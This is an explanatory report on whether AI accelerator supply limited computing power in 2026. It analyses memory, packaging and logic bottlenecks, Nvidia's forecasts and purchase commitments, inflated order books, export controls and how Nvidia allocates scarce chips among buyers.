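# Whether chip supply limits AI computing power, and how rental and resale markets share out what is left

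## What it means for chip supply to be the binding constraint

Companies build and run large AI models on accelerators, chips that carry out huge numbers of simple arithmetic operations at once. Nvidia's H100 and B200 GPUs, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium are all accelerators. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) notes that they outperform the general-purpose processor in an ordinary computer by several orders of magnitude at this work. They are also the most expensive item in an AI data centre. Accelerators supply compute, the computing power available for AI. One can count compute in chips, in hours of chip use, or in FLOP (single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers).

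Models need compute for training and for inference, which means running the finished model. In training, a developer passes text, images or other data through the model and repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers to improve its outputs. A large training run ties up many thousands of connected chips for weeks or months. Inference takes far fewer chips per request, but there are a great many requests, and they can go to many different sites. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), puts inference at up to two-thirds of all compute in 2026.

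The AI chip supply chain depends on a few companies. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom (which works with Google) design accelerators but outsource manufacturing, chiefly to TSMC in Taiwan. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, that sits beside the processor. Server makers such as Dell and Supermicro build the finished chips into racks. The largest buyers are hyperscalers, the giant cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta. Neoclouds such as CoreWeave are smaller cloud companies that mainly rent out accelerators, and AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of the computing power they use. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the supply chain, puts one designer's share of accelerators at about 86 percent and TSMC's share of the advanced packaging that joins processor to memory at roughly 90 percent. If one of these companies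 falls short, its customers have almost no alternative suppliers.

*American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, concludes that chip production became "a binding constraint" on the growth of compute in 2026. CNAS wants tight controls on chip exports to China, and the executives it quotes either sell chips or want more of them, so its conclusion calls for some caution. But "binding constraint" has an exact meaning, and the claim can be tested.

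### The smallest of four numbers

An input is the binding constraint on a total if more of that input would raise the total while more of any other input would not. For anyone who wants to use accelerators, four quantities matter:

usable compute = min(chips suppliers can deliver, chips the buyer can power, chips the buyer can pay for, chips the buyer may legally buy)

"Min" means the smallest of the four limits. A hypothetical cloud company is planning its next year. Its suppliers can deliver 100,000 chips, and it has buildings and electricity for 120,000, money for 150,000 and a licence for 130,000. It will run 100,000 chips, and a new power line would not raise that number. The table shows what happens as the limits are relaxed one after another.

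| Stage | Deliverable | Can power | Can pay for | May buy | Usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100,000 | 120,000 | 150,000 | 130,000 | 100,000 |
| Suppliers find 40,000 more chips | 140,000 | 120,000 | 150,000 | 130,000 | 120,000 |
| The company adds power for 30,000 | 140,000 | 150,000 | 150,000 | 130,000 | 130,000 |
| The government drops the licence limit | 140,000 | 150,000 | 150,000 | no limit | 140,000 |

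If the company gets 40,000 more chips, it can use only 20,000 of them, because it has electricity for only 120,000 in total. Once it has more electricity, the licence limits how many it can use. When that limit is lifted, the company is short of chips again.

According to CNAS, power for data centres was the most common limit in 2024 and 2025, and chips became the most common limit in 2026. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in February 2026 that the bottleneck "goes back and forth. Right now, again, it's chips." The scarcest component in turn limits how many chips can be delivered, since spare memory is useless without the packaging to attach it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) traces how the scarcest component changed from packaging to memory during 2025.

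The four numbers in the formula affect one another, although the formula treats them as independent. CNAS points out that a company expecting to run short of power will order fewer chips, which gives manufacturers less reason to expand. Scarcity also raises the price of chips, so a fixed budget buys fewer of them. A small buyer may therefore experience a worldwide shortage of chips as a shortage of money, and both descriptions are correct. A count of chips also has to allow for differences in performance, since a B200 does far more work than the older H200.

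### What one more chip is worth

Economists call the value of one more unit of a limiting input its shadow price. Suppose each chip in operation earns the invented company $10,000 more than it costs to buy and run. At the start, the shadow price of a chip is $10,000, so the company would pay up to that much above the going price to get another. The shadow price of electricity is zero, because the company has no chips for extra electricity to power. After 20,000 more chips arrive, electricity becomes the limiting input, and another chip is worth nothing to the company until it finds more power. A shadow price therefore holds only for small changes, and a high shadow price today is poor evidence about the value of the millionth extra chip.

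An accelerator's list price may not reveal how scarce chips are. Large buyers negotiate privately, and when orders exceed output, suppliers often ration chips among customers, which is known as allocation, instead of raising the price until demand falls to match supply. IFP cites reports that some TSMC customers offered double the regular price for manufacturing capacity, which is indirect evidence of a high shadow price. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in February 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI would quadruple their revenue if they had twice the compute, but he had a commercial interest in saying so because Nvidia was selling them chips. Hourly rental prices are a better gauge because they change daily and don't depend on an executive's claims.

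### The world's total, one buyer's share, and who can train

"Chips are the bottleneck" can mean that chip supply limits the world's total compute, how much one company or country can obtain, or who can train a large model. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) shows how chip supply can limit total computing power while the biggest buyers keep growing. A chip factory takes three to five years to build, but a large AI company can expand in the meantime by taking a bigger share of the existing chips. The report cites an estimate that a single AI company may own between 10 and 40 percent of the world's data-centre AI chips. It also judges that by 2030 a developer could train a model with 100,000 times the compute of GPT-4, the leading language model of 2023, whereas continuing at the current growth rate would require only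 10,000 times. It concludes that chip production will probably not stop the largest models from growing at current rates before 2030, provided that investors keep paying. Other buyers could still face a severe shortage.

A company may also fail to get chips when the world has plenty, because it is under an export ban or is a newcomer with no established relationship with Nvidia.

Who can train depends on how the chips are divided as well as on how many there are. Suppose a large run takes 100,000 chips and the world has a million. Ten companies with 100,000 each could all train, but if a hundred companies had 10,000 each, none could do it alone. Doubling the supply would still leave each of the hundred with too few, unless some of them pooled their chips. For academic researchers the obstacle is mostly money. CNAS reports that Congress approved $30 million through fiscal year 2026 for the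 National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing, compared with roughly $690 billion of planned capital spending by the hyperscalers. Universities could not compete with that even if chip factories had spare capacity, though a shortage does raise the price of the little they can afford.

### Fixed factories and new ones

In the short run the number of factories is fixed, so higher prices do little to increase output and mainly determine who gets the chips. IFP describes the supply of AI chips in 2026 as almost completely inelastic, meaning that it hardly responds to price. CNAS traces this to TSMC and the main memory makers spending less on new plant in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, partly because they remembered building too much after the pandemic.

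In the long run, manufacturers add capacity when prices rise. Uko (2026), in *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity*, reported billion-dollar agreements between Nvidia and six suppliers, with the extra capacity due from 2027 through 2028. Nvidia announced further agreements in November 2026, some to expand production at existing factories, which is generally quicker than building new ones. Any claim that supply limits compute therefore needs a date. TSMC's chief executive said in April 2026 that supply would not meet demand until 2027, while the head of SK Hynix has said that the memory shortage could last until 2030.

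The supply of AI chips can grow somewhat even in the short run, for example when AI companies outbid phone makers for production lines that both use. In August 2026 Nvidia forecast growth of about 70 percent for its next fiscal year and said that supply was limiting it. Three months later it raised the forecast to roughly 75 percent, according to Kerravala's *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (2026). If supply still limited the forecast in November, suppliers had managed to offer a little more within one quarter.

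### Restrictions on buyers

The last of the four numbers, what a buyer may legally buy, is a demand-side restriction, meaning a legal or voluntary limit on what buyers may purchase or use. Export controls are the main example. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that the US controls of 2022 and 2023 restrict chips above set performance thresholds. They work as intended only if someone can check who uses a chip after its sale and whether a barred company is getting the same compute through a cloud service. The controls provide no way to check either. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS, extended them to remote use (BIS 2026). Licences are also demand-side restrictions, and so would be a cap on the size of training runs, whether a government imposed it or the labs agreed to it.

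A supply-side limit restricts chip production. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes monitoring chip production and considers banning all new AI chips as a fallback. If the ban held, the world's stock of accelerators would shrink as old ones wore out, regardless of demand. A restriction on buyers would not necessarily reduce the total, because someone else may get the chips.

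### The case in four premises

One can set out the full argument that chip supply governs compute, and that restrictions on particular buyers therefore leave the total alone, as follows:

1. Buyers purchase and use all the chips that factories make.
2. At current prices, buyers would take more.
3. No other input, such as electricity or credit, runs out before chips do.
4. Restrictions change who buys chips but not how many buyers take in total.

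Conclusion: the world's usable compute rises and falls with factory output, and shutting out one group of buyers passes its chips to another.

Read literally, the first premise was false in late 2025, because Nvidia had about 700,000 unsold H200s, according to IFP. Combined sales of the H100 and H200 had dropped from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. Yet Nvidia said that chips of this generation already in data centres were fully utilised, and customers were waiting for 3.6 million of the newer Blackwell chips. American buyers did not want the H200 at the asking price. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million by January 2026, but they needed permission from the US government and then the Chinese government, so the binding limit on those chips was legal. The premise is safer as a claim about factory capacity than as a claim about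 every finished chip.

The usual evidence for the second premise is the order book. Martin (2026), in *What Nvidia’s Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania*, reported that meeting customers' forecasts would have doubled Nvidia's revenue in its next fiscal year. Nvidia then expected 70 percent growth, which would leave more than $100 billion of demand unmet. Some resellers quoted waits of up to a year. But buyers exaggerate their demand in a shortage. CNAS notes that chip customers placed double orders after the pandemic, which left manufacturers with excess capacity. TSMC's chief executive has admitted to being "very nervous" about whether AI demand is real.

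Falling rents are harder to fake, and they would count against the premise that chip supply is the binding constraint. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply" in late November 2026. A fall in rents shows that one more chip is worth less than before, not that it is worth nothing, and rents can fall simply because factories have delivered more chips. The premise fails only when owners cannot find users at a rent that covers the cost of running the chip, or when buyers refuse new chips at the going price.

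The third premise would be false if chip owners had a large stock of chips they had paid for but could not plug in. Reports from autumn 2026 make this a live possibility. *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion* (Bryant, 2026) lists shortages of equipment and labour and slow permits among the causes of delay at data-centre projects. *AI investment doubts rise, but chip demand keeps surging* (Chen, 2026) adds power to the list and reports that hundreds of billions of dollars in spending may be deferred. But the premise concerns all buyers together, so a delay at one building is little evidence against it. One company can be short of power without making the premise false, as long as others have the power and space to use the chips and buy them instead. Microsoft, for example, still named energy as its main worry in late 2025, a few months before OpenAI's executives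 named chips.

The fourth premise depends on the second and third, because a chip withdrawn from one buyer goes to another only if someone else wants it and can power it. Unsold stock after a restriction would refute the premise. But when regulatory uncertainty held up H200 sales to China in March 2026, Nvidia moved its manufacturing capacity at TSMC to its newer Vera Rubin chips, which American companies had already ordered. The switch may even have increased total compute. IFP estimates that each H200 made for China deprives American buyers of 1.7 times its processing performance in B200s, because both chips use the same scarce memory.

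The November rule is a harder test of the premise that chip supply is the binding constraint, because it affected chips that manufacturers had already built. Stan (2026), in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*, reported that sellers were offering thousands of B300s, among Nvidia's most advanced chips, and that Asian data centres were trying to rent spare capacity to Americans as prices dipped. This is consistent with either the first fortnight of redistribution or a glut. The premise holds if new users are running the chips within a few months, but fails if the chips are still for sale at ever lower prices.

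Quickly reselling chips to other buyers would preserve total computing power in the short run, but a rule that permanently removes a large group of buyers lowers the price manufacturers can expect, which weakens the case for building the next factory. The effect also depends on where chips may go. CNAS favours keeping chips from China but warns against restricting exports to allies, because American companies rely on data centres there. It argues that without access to those data centres, powered buildings could become the binding constraint again, in which case the restriction would reduce total computing power.

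## How accelerators are made and which component limits output

Every accelerator needs processor silicon, stacks of memory and a place on a packaging line, so the first of the four numbers behind usable compute is itself the smallest of three:

deliverable chips = min(chips the processor silicon allows, chips the memory allows, chips the packaging lines can assemble)

### From wafer to accelerator

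Production starts with a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimetres across. TSMC prints the circuits of dozens of processors on each wafer, then cuts it into rectangular pieces called dies. Leading accelerators in 2025 used TSMC's 5-nanometre and 3-nanometre processes. These names refer to generations of technology and no longer correspond to the size of any part of the chip. The industry calls this silicon advanced logic, to distinguish it from memory. The research group Epoch AI estimates that a 5-nanometre wafer costs about $17,500 and a 3-nanometre wafer about $20,000. Accelerator dies are very large, which makes them more likely to contain a defect. Typically, between 50 and 85 percent of dies made with these processes pass testing.

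SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM by stacking several layers of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, into one unit that feeds data to the processor very quickly. Nvidia's H100 carries 80 gigabytes of HBM and its B300 carries 288. According to *AI infrastructure supply and demand* (2026), a survey of 42 companies' disclosures by the data service SEC-API.io, a gigabyte of HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of standard DRAM.

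TSMC then joins the processor and memory using CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). It places the processor dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with dense, short wiring, because conventional packaging can't fit enough connections. TSMC makes several interposers on each wafer, so analysts count packaging capacity in wafers too. If a package fails, the working processor and memory attached to it are wasted. Epoch AI puts the success rate of the mature version, CoWoS-S, at 95 to 99 percent. The newer CoWoS-L, which TSMC introduced for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, started with a lower success rate and improved through 2025.

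In its study of the parts that went into AI chips in 2025, Epoch AI assumes that TSMC fabricates an accelerator's logic about 16 weeks before the chip ships and packages the chip about 8 weeks before it ships. The memory has to arrive before packaging begins. On this schedule, a new order would take about four months to fill even if every supplier had spare capacity. Epoch's quarterly dataset uses a shorter lag of 10 weeks for logic because it counts from the day TSMC completes a wafer.

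| Part | Main makers | Time before shipment | Spending by four designers in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic | TSMC | about 16 weeks | $7.0 billion |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | at least 8 weeks | $31.5 billion |
| CoWoS packaging | TSMC | about 8 weeks | $8.3 billion |

The four designers are Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, and the spending figures are Epoch's estimates. A component's share of the cost is a poor guide to whether it limits output. Packaging made up less than a fifth of component spending in 2024, but it limited the total supply of accelerators late that year.

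### Why capacity takes years to add

A logic or memory maker that wants more capacity has to wait for new machines, however much money it has. *AI infrastructure supply and demand* reports that chipmaking tools now take 12 to 24 months to arrive, compared with about 6 before. The Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest circuits, and it expects to produce only about 30 percent more of its standard model in 2027.

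Smaller suppliers also need time to expand. In November 2026, the Taiwanese company Kinsus, which makes substrates, the boards on which finished packages sit, agreed to expand its capacity for Nvidia by more than 3.5 times. Production should begin in the second half of 2027, and the companies aim to have the additional capacity in the third quarter of 2028, nearly two years after the agreement.

Packaging capacity has grown faster. TSMC could process roughly 13,000 to 16,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 a year later and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025, according to analysts' figures collected by Epoch AI. Nvidia is also expanding packaging with two other firms, Amkor and SPIL. Memory makers, by contrast, will have no new capacity before 2027. Epoch AI notes that large customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and even its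 EUV machines. These offers are a sign of severe shortage, but customer funding will not make the machines arrive sooner.

### How Epoch AI estimated the use of each part

No company publishes how many wafers go into accelerators, so Epoch's study of 2025 uses the designers' revenue to estimate the number of chips, and then the number of each part those chips needed. It compares these estimates with the world's supply of each part.

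Chip designers report sales for a whole division, not by chip model. Epoch AI assumes how those sales split between models, then divides by an estimated average price. If a company sells $30 billion of accelerators, an estimated price of $30,000 gives a million chips, but if the true average was $33,000, the company sold about 909,000. An error in the price therefore causes an error in the estimate of every part.

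Revenue also leaves out chips that a company has built but not sold, so Epoch AI adds the chips and parts in Nvidia's and AMD's inventories. It also adds chips that could not be sold because of export rules, including 600,000 to 700,000 of Nvidia's H20s, which had used up logic, memory and packaging.

Epoch then applies three formulas:

logic wafers = chips ÷ (chips' worth of dies per wafer × share of dies that work × share of packages that work)

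CoWoS wafers = chips ÷ (packages per wafer × share of packages that work)

HBM spending = chips × gigabytes per chip × price per gigabyte ÷ share of packages that work

The share of working packages appears in all three, because a failed package wastes everything in it.

Epoch estimates the supply of each part differently. For logic, it starts from TSMC's published revenue, which included $10.08 billion from 5-nanometre wafers in the last quarter of 2025. At $17,500 a wafer, that is 576,000 wafers. TSMC has roughly 90 percent of the world's capacity, so the world total was about 640,000. For memory, Epoch uses Micron's estimates of the whole HBM market, which were $18 billion for 2024 and $35 billion for 2025. TSMC doesn't disclose its packaging capacity, so Epoch draws a straight line between analysts' year-end figures. It then shifts each estimate back to the months when the 2025 chips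 were using that part. That gives 3.2 to 3.5 million logic wafers, about $31.6 billion of HBM and 580,000 to 625,000 CoWoS wafers.

Many of these inputs are guesses within a range. Epoch assumes, for example, that a 3-nanometre wafer costs about $17,000 to $22,000, with a central estimate of $20,000. To see how much the guesses matter, Epoch runs a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value for each uncertain input, with values near the middle more likely, and calculates the shares. Epoch repeats this many times and reports the middle result and the range that contains 90 percent of results.

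In the study, the four designers used over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM in 2025, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic. Epoch's quarterly dataset, which treats timing and inventory somewhat differently, gives about 87 percent for packaging, 90 percent for HBM and 10 percent for logic. These differences are far smaller than the gap between logic and the other two components.

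The individual percentages are less certain. Epoch has to estimate die sizes, yields and the contents of Nvidia's inventory. It also leaves out unfinished stock at Google and Amazon, so it probably understates their use. The simulation picks each input independently, so if several estimates are wrong in the same direction, for instance because they come from the same analyst, the true uncertainty is wider than the reported range. For packaging in the first quarter of 2025, many of the simulated results had the four designers using more than the world could supply.

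Outside estimates partly support Epoch's. Epoch estimates that Nvidia's packaging used 187,000 wafers in 2024, close to JP Morgan's estimate of 192,000. For Google in 2025, Epoch estimates 81,000 wafers and JP Morgan 96,000, but JP Morgan's figure includes everything made through Google's partner Broadcom. The website SemiWiki also agrees with Epoch on AMD's and Google's shares of packaging, but this is weaker evidence because Epoch takes its capacity figures partly from SemiWiki.

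### What a share of use can and cannot prove

The four designers use 12 percent of the world's advanced logic wafers, so doubling their output would require everyone else to give up about one wafer in seven. But they already use 90 percent of packaging capacity, so taking all the rest would let them grow by only 11 percent. Any further growth would have to wait for new packaging lines.

The designers can also afford to outbid phone and PC makers for logic. If a wafer yields about 40 good dies and an accelerator needs two of them, doubling the price of a $17,500 wafer adds roughly $1,000 to the cost of each accelerator. Nvidia keeps about three-quarters of its revenue after production costs, so it could absorb that easily, while a phone maker with thinner margins could not. Epoch therefore calls logic a softer constraint than packaging or HBM. It is still a constraint, because other customers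 have contracts and TSMC has reasons to keep those customers. Apple alone probably uses more 3-nanometre wafers than the four AI designers combined.

However, these shares alone do not show whether a component is scarce. Manufacturers make HBM and CoWoS packages almost entirely for AI, so AI companies would take most of the output even in a glut. The designers' share also depends on how much other buyers take. The four designers used only about 64 percent of HBM in the last quarter of 2024, and reports suggest that Chinese companies were stockpiling much of the rest before an export ban. The designers' share jumped in the next quarter partly because those buyers left the market, which by itself would have made memory easier to get.

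The capacity that Epoch cannot assign to the four designers is ambiguous for the same reason. It may be idle, other chip companies may be using it, or the estimates may be wrong. Prices, waiting times and customers' willingness to pay in advance are better evidence of a shortage, and in 2026 all three indicated a shortage of memory.

### One year of packaging in accelerators

The number of accelerators that can be made from a packaging wafer depends on how many packages fit on it. Epoch AI calculates this from the area of the processor dies and a standard 11 by 11 millimetres for each HBM stack. An accelerator similar to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, has two dies of 25 by 32 millimetres and eight HBM stacks. Side by side, the dies form a block of 50 by 32 millimetres, and four stacks along each long side bring it to 50 by 54.

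If the outer 3 millimetres of the wafer are unusable, a regular grid holds only about 16 packages of this size. The remaining area is enough for 25, but rectangles leave gaps at the edge of a circle. We assume that 90 percent of packages work, a little below Epoch's range for the mature process, and that each logic wafer yields 40 good processor dies.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
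| Packaging wafers in the year | middle of Epoch's range | about 600,000 |
| Packages started | 600,000 × 16 | 9.6 million |
| Working accelerators | 9.6 million × 0.9 | 8.6 million |
| Processor dies used | 9.6 million × 2 | 19.2 million |
| Logic wafers used | 19.2 million ÷ 40 | 480,000 |
| Share of the world's advanced logic | 480,000 ÷ 3.35 million | about 14 percent |

The world's packaging lines could thus have assembled about 8.6 million large accelerators from a year's wafers. One package more or fewer per wafer changes the total by 540,000. The actual number differed because companies make chips of many sizes. Around 30 packages fit on a wafer if each has a single die and six stacks, so the same lines can assemble nearly twice as many older, smaller accelerators. When designers move to larger packages, the number of chips can stop growing while total computing power increases.

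The last row is close to Epoch's 12 percent, but it isn't independent evidence because it uses Epoch's capacity estimates. It does show how packaging lines can be full while accelerators use only a small share of the world's logic chip output.

Designers can, however, add memory to an accelerator without making its package larger. If all 9.6 million packages carried 192 gigabytes, as Nvidia's B200 does, they would need 1.8 billion gigabytes in total. With the B300's 288 gigabytes, they would need 2.8 billion. Moving from the B200 to the B300 therefore raises demand for memory by half and leaves demand for packaging about the same.

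### From packaging to memory to 3-nanometre logic

Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used 98 percent of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99 percent in the first quarter of 2025. TSMC then added lines quickly, and the figure fell to between 83 and 86 percent for the rest of 2025. But in mid-2025, stocks of the older CoWoS-S packages reportedly built up while CoWoS-L, which Blackwell needs, was still hard to get.

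By contrast, the designers' share of HBM rose from about 64 percent at the end of 2024 to 97 percent at the end of 2025. Their new chips carried much more memory, and US rules had ended HBM sales to China. Nvidia's spending on HBM nearly tripled in 2025, to about $24.3 billion, while the HBM market only doubled. SK Hynix and Micron had sold their entire output for the year.

In 2026 the shortage spread from HBM to ordinary memory, because a factory that switches to HBM makes far less DRAM in total. DRAM contract prices tripled in six months, rising 93 to 98 percent in the first quarter and another 58 to 63 percent in the second, according to *AI infrastructure supply and demand*. Over the same period Micron's volume grew by only a few percent, while its gross margin (the part of revenue left after production costs) reached 85 percent. These figures are consistent with factories already running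 at full capacity.

TechSoda's *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity* disputes part of this account, arguing that certification is now the limit. HBM is a custom part, and Nvidia has to test and approve each memory maker's version for each generation of accelerator. A company that misses approval usually waits for the next generation. In June 2026 Nvidia approved all three makers for its new Rubin chips, but early estimates gave SK Hynix 60 to 70 percent of the orders and Samsung 20 to 30 percent.

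Certification affects which memory maker gets the business, and it can limit total supply if an unapproved company has idle production lines. But all three makers are approved and report that they cannot meet demand, so another certificate would mostly move memory from one customer to another. Limited capacity explains the rise in prices better than certification does.

The packaging shortage may shrink in 2026 and still limit chip supply. The research firm TrendForce, which TechSoda cites, expects TSMC to reach 120,000 to 140,000 CoWoS wafers a month by the end of the year and the shortfall to fall from about 20 percent to about 10. Epoch AI's figure for the same date is lower, at 90,000 to 110,000. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said in July that packaging was so tight that it was limiting his customers' growth. Even a 10 percent shortfall would leave some customers without chips.

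The case for 3-nanometre logic as the next bottleneck rests more on forecasts. Nvidia is moving to that process with Rubin, and Google's newest TPU and AMD's MI350 already use it. Epoch expects advanced logic to become a more serious limit over the next few years. In July, Intel, which sells processors for ordinary servers, reported one of the worst shortages in its history and listed leading-edge logic among the causes, along with silicon wafers, memory and substrates. None of this shows that logic held back accelerators more than memory did in 2026. But as AI chip designers' share of wafers grows, it gets harder for them to expand by outbidding phone makers. With 12 percent of the world's 3-nanometre wafers, they had room to grow eightfold, but with half they could at most double their output.

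### What suppliers expect for 2027

By late August 2026 the four main suppliers had described their prospects as follows, according to *AI infrastructure supply and demand*.

| Supplier | Outlook | Investment or commitments |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Packaging is limiting customers' growth | $60–64 billion of investment in 2026, with 10 to 20 percent for packaging, and much more in later years |
| SK Hynix | Worst memory shortage in history in 2027; demand above capacity beyond 2030 | $26.5 billion raised for new capacity |
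| Samsung | Serving AI customers "despite limited capacity" | First samples of its next HBM generation shipped |
| Micron | Tight beyond 2027, with no date at which supply will catch up | $22 billion in customer deposits and commitments |

SEC-API.io's survey forecasts that the packaging shortage will end during 2027, so memory is the component that suppliers and analysts most agree will stay scarce. Memory makers benefit from that forecast, because customers who expect several years of shortage will sign long contracts at high prices. Their investment plans are better evidence than their statements. SK Hynix would be reckless to raise $26.5 billion for factories that open around 2027 if it privately expected the shortage to end then. It could still be wrong, as memory makers have been in previous booms.

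### Nvidia's forecast

Nvidia buys from all four suppliers, so its forecasts reflect all of their limits. On 26 August 2026, it forecast growth of 70 percent, while its customers' forecasts implied 100 percent. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, said the same day in Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that supply would remain a bottleneck at least until the end of the next fiscal year, in January 2028. Martin notes that analysts then expected revenue of about $411 billion in the current fiscal year. From that base, 100 percent growth would give $822 billion and 70 percent would give $699 billion, a difference of $123 billion.

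These figures are for revenue, and the number of chips will grow more slowly. Nvidia has told customers to expect price increases of more than 15 percent on its main systems from the start of 2027. If all its prices rose by 15 percent, a 70 percent increase in revenue would mean it sold only about 48 percent more of the same hardware. Computing power could still grow faster than that, because a Rubin chip does more work than the Blackwell chip it replaces.

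Nvidia backed the forecast with orders, raising its purchase commitments to suppliers from $119 billion to $279 billion in one quarter, mainly for memory, according to its *Q2FY27 CFO Commentary*. The commitments had reached $390 billion by late October, according to Shilov's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Kerravala adds that the supply agreements run to the end of the decade.

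The outlook improved slightly in November. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to 25 October, about 7 percent more than the $108 billion it had forecast in August, and predicted $130 billion for the following quarter (Wheatley, 2026, *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*). The raised growth forecast of 75 percent for the next fiscal year therefore applies to a higher base, so the increase in dollars is larger than the five-point rise suggests.

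New US export controls arrived in the same month. On 1 December Kress said that demand still exceeded supply despite them, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang’s Return* (2026). Nvidia had already excluded sales of data-centre processors to China from its forecast, so the new rules took little away from it, and her statement is weaker evidence of their effect on demand than it might seem.

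### Can one believe a seller who reports a shortage?

Nvidia gains when people believe its chips are scarce, because customers order earlier and accept higher prices, and investors worry less about a bubble. Gerut (2026), in *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast*, reported that the shares rose more than 4 percent after the August announcement. A company that says it could sell twice as much with enough supply can also blame any slowdown on its suppliers rather than weak demand.

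But Nvidia also warned in August that memory prices had risen more than it expected and would cut its gross margin from 75 percent to between 71 and 72 percent by the end of the year. A company inventing a shortage to please investors would be unlikely to invent bad news about its margin. The $390 billion of commitments would also be an expensive way to fake a shortage, since Nvidia may have to pay for parts it cannot use. Other designers have made similar commitments. Broadcom's rose from $132 million at the end of its last fiscal year to $128.1 billion by June 2026, and AMD's more than tripled to about $30 billion.

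Designers' commitments show that they expect future demand, but they may also be meant to keep supply from competitors. AMD and Google cannot buy memory that Nvidia has reserved. In a shortage, each designer has reason to reserve more than it needs, which makes the shortage worse for everyone else.

Customers can behave in the same way. Suppose a cloud company needs 10,000 accelerators and expects to receive half of whatever it orders. It will order 20,000, or place the same order with two sellers and cancel one later. If all buyers do this, the order book is twice as large as the demand, and it shrinks suddenly once chips become easy to get. Reported waiting times give buyers good reason to over-order. One systems company told Martin that some sellers quoted 12 to 16 weeks, while Supermicro, which had built up stock in advance, could ship certain models in about two weeks.

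Even moderate double ordering could account for Nvidia's entire shortage. For every $100 of revenue this year, customers' forecasts in August implied $200 next year, while suppliers could support $170. If true demand was 15 percent below those forecasts, there was no gap. At the November growth rate of 75 percent, a difference of 12.5 percent would be enough. Ordinary optimism could easily inflate forecasts that much, even without deliberate double ordering.

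Suppliers protect themselves by asking for money in advance. Micron's customers have made deposits and commitments, and the chip designer Marvell has paid $870 million to reserve wafers and substrates. Buyers seldom pay deposits on orders they plan to cancel. But Nvidia based its figure of 100 percent growth on customers' forecasts, which require no payment. Deposits from chip designers to memory makers don't show that the designers' own customers intend to buy what they forecast.

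The size of the reported shortage also depends partly on how much financial support Nvidia gives its customers. The company had invested nearly $50 billion in leading AI labs by August, and it guarantees part of some neoclouds' revenue so that they can borrow. It expects the labs that rely on its financial support to provide roughly a quarter of its business in the next fiscal year. On a forecast of $699 billion, that is about $175 billion, more than the $123 billion gap between demand and supply. If Nvidia withdrew its support, the labs would still want the chips and would probably find some of the money elsewhere.

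Evidence from actual purchases is harder to dismiss. Memory buyers accepted a tripling of prices in half a year, and cloud companies took delivery of more chips in the autumn than Nvidia had planned to sell them. But some of the demand behind high prices can still come from hoarding. Credo, which makes cables and connection chips for data centres, reported a 405 percent increase in raw-material stocks while describing no shortage of its own. Companies add to demand while they build up such stocks and reduce it when they run them down. The memory shortage of 2026 was real by every available measure, but the size of the shortage reflected in Nvidia's order book is uncertain, and a modest change in buyers' confidence could close much of the gap between supply and demand before any new factory opens.

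## How new chips are divided among buyers, and who can train large models

Even allowing for exaggerated orders, Nvidia could not supply all its customers on time in 2026, so it had to choose which of them would wait. It sells most of the world's accelerators and says it never allocates them to the highest bidder. Its choices therefore strongly influence which companies can train large models.

### From forecast to delivery

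Before ordering, customers tell Nvidia how many chips they expect to need, and Nvidia arranges its own supplies to match. A customer has no claim on the chips until it places a purchase order. Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told Patel in an April 2026 interview (*Jensen Huang*) that the company divides scarce chips "first in, first out". The one exception he gave is that Nvidia may serve someone else first if a customer's data centre isn't ready or lacks some other component.

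Making an exception to the queue when a buyer's building is not ready is good for total compute as well as for Nvidia's sales. Suppose the company at the front of the queue has ordered 10,000 chips, but its building will open six months late. If Nvidia delivers anyway, the chips sit unused, which wastes about 44 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is the use of one accelerator for one hour). If the next customer has a finished building, Nvidia can send the chips there and supply the late company from a later batch.

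By November Nvidia was also considering whether customers had funding. 东方财富网's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026), a Chinese account of that month's earnings call, reports that all customers pay the same prices and that Nvidia considers first whether a customer's site is ready and its money is in place. A month earlier, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed in Dina's *‘I don’t even need you guys’* (2026), Huang had told the heads of neoclouds to make their own customers pay upfront. Such payments make it easier for a neocloud to show that it can pay for its order.

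Buyers may soon have to pass a security evaluation as well. According to *Nvidia Tightens Security Ahead of Jensen Huang's Hearings* (Yildirim, 2026), Nvidia announced a national security team on 30 November that will evaluate the risks posed by its customers. A customer that failed would presumably lose its place in the queue, however early it had ordered.

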